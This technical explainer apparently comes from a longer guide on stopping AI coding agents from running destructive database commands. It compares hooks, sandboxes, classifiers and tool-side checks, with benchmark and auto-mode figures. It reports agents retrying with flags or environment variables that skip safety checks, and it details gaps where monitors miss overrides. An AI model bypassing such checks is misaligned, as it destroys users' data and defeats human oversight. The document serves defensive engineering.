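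A sandbox guards against the script better than a name rule does. The University of Vermont says that Claude Code's sandbox covers a command and every process it starts. A sandbox that blocks connections to the production server would stop the first three routes, whatever the script's name, but it would also block harmless reads.

### How often command checks miss a script

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing checks miss destructive project scripts with harmless names. In each of its 102 tasks, a user makes an ordinary request, such as deploying a project, and the project's own tool also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. The harmful code is in a script, a Makefile (a file of named build commands), a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each task also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

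| What approves the commands | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | None |
| CARE, a rule-based checker | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| A model that reads the whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper, which runs the command first | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CARE checks the command's syntax and file paths against fixed rules and passes unclear cases to a model. It beat no approval by two tasks out of 102, which could easily be chance. The model with the whole conversation prevented far more harm, but mainly by blocking commands indiscriminately. It also blocked most of the safe twins, because it had no way to tell them from the harmful versions.

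These percentages don't show how often agents cause damage in daily work, because Wu and colleagues planted the harm in every dangerous task. Each system ran each task only once, and the classifier in auto mode used a model from OpenAI rather than one from Anthropic. On a second benchmark of 682 development tasks, where less of the harm was hidden in tools, CARE reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7 to 15.0 percent. Name rules seem to help somewhat when the danger is in the command, but hardly at all when it is in a file the command runs.

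One of the 102 tasks closely resembles `bin/refresh`. The user asks the agent to run `make migrate`, but the Makefile also drops three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper, Wu and colleagues' system, ran it in an isolated copy of the workspace and found that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 KB. Caper blocked the change and restored the file. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

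That database was a file in the project folder. Caper disables the network while it tries out a command, so if the production database were on a remote server, Caper would record a failed connection instead of the dropped tables. It could still block the command because of the unexpected connection, but it would have no evidence of what the reset does.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results from real sessions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted without the user's authorization. That sample is small and includes only actions that someone had noticed. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

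The classifier can sometimes use more than a command's name. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier takes the script's contents into account because they are in an earlier tool call. But it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the output of those calls. If a colleague wrote `bin/refresh` last year, the classifier can judge the script only by its name, even if the agent printed the file before running it. Anthropic omits the output so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the decision.

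### When a rule blocks a harmless reset

Name rules also block harmless commands. Suppose the agent follows Sundarani's advice and creates a temporary database for an experiment. If it then runs `npx prisma migrate reset --force`, the hook blocks the command, although the database holds nothing of value and will soon delete itself. Prisma's guidance for agents allows resets of a throwaway database made for the current task and requires a human for anything else. The hook can't make that distinction because the command's text is the same whichever database it resets.

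Even the example hook in Anthropic's documentation matches command names. It blocks `rm -rf /tmp/build`, a command that deletes a folder of temporary build files.

A single false block does little harm, since the agent can report it or create a fresh database. Repeated false blocks may lead the user to delete the rule, which also removes the protection from production. The Rails marker avoids most false blocks by allowing `db:reset` on a database marked `development`.

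Changing the rule from deny to ask leaves the decision to a person, but it adds to prompt fatigue. Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Many of those commands were surely fine, but someone who approves nearly everything is likely to also approve a reset they should have refused.

A hook can do better because it is a program that can look up the target. It could read the database's address and block the reset unless the address belongs to a known scratch server. But the hook runs with Claude Code's environment variables, while Prisma may get `DATABASE_URL` from the project's `.env` file. If the hook doesn't read the same file, it may check one database while Prisma resets another. The same guard would be simpler and more reliable inside Prisma than in a hook the user has to write.

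### Effect-side guards attached to a single command

Moving a check into the tool doesn't by itself stop it from depending on command names. Prisma's consent check has access to the connection string and the planned operation, but Prisma documents it for commands like `migrate reset --force`. It probably doesn't run when `migrate diff` wipes a database passed to it as the shadow database. A developer at Prisma had to decide which commands count as destructive, just as the author of a hook does, and a command missing from the list gets no check.

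Rails has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since `db:migrate` can drop a table without calling the marker check. Railway's delay originally had this weakness too, because it covered deletions in the dashboard but not `volumeDelete`.

RDS avoids this when deleting an instance because the check is part of the deletion itself. Prisma could similarly put its check in the code that drops tables and have every command use that code, with an exception for real shadow databases.

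### Catching the override in the next command

A harness check and an effect-side guard work better together than either does alone. Anthropic describes a case from its internal log in which a command failed a deployment tool's safety check, and the agent retried with a flag that skipped the check. The harness's auto mode is designed to block the retry because it could affect shared infrastructure.

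The same combination can protect the database in the `bin/refresh` example. Suppose the user adds `DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK` to the list of names in the hook shown earlier:

1. The agent runs `bin/refresh`. The hook finds nothing on its list, and the script starts.
2. The script calls `db:reset`. Rails finds the marker `production` and stops with an error that includes the override.
3. The agent follows the error message and proposes `DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK=1 bin/refresh`.
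4. The hook finds the variable's name and blocks the command.

The first command contained nothing the harness could use to detect a database operation. After the Rails error, the agent has to write the override into the next command, where name matching works well. Overrides also make better patterns than commands because their names are long, distinctive and rarely part of harmless work. Good candidates are `--accept-data-loss` for Prisma and `--no-deletion-protection` for RDS. Plain `--force` is less suitable because Git and many other tools use it for routine tasks.

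A hook can also make Claude Code ask the user instead of blocking the command. This prompt would be rare, and the Rails error naming production would be in the same session, so the user would have more information for deciding than with an ordinary request to run `bin/refresh`.

A hook is safer than a permission rule for detecting a variable assignment at the start of a command, because Claude Code ignores such assignments when it compares a command with deny and ask rules. The hook should omit the optional `if` filter, which also removes these assignments.

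This behavior helps with Prisma, because an ask rule for `npx prisma migrate reset *` still matches when the agent puts the consent variable in front. Anthropic documents that ask rules prompt the user even in auto mode. Prisma can't verify that a person agreed to the reset, but Claude Code can ask the user directly. The ask rule would have to replace the deny rule shown earlier, which blocks the reset even after the user has agreed.

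An override is harder for the harness to detect when it is a change to a file. To unprotect a database managed with Terraform, an agent edits `deletion_protection` to `false` and runs `terraform apply`. In auto mode, the classifier doesn't check edits inside the project folder. It does check the `apply` command and can find the edit among the earlier tool calls, but it has to connect the two.

A hook also can't detect an override saved outside the command it checks. If a developer adds `DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK=1` to `bin/refresh` to stop Rails errors on copied databases, the agent still types the same harmless-looking name. The hook finds no match, Rails skips its check, and the first run deletes the production data.
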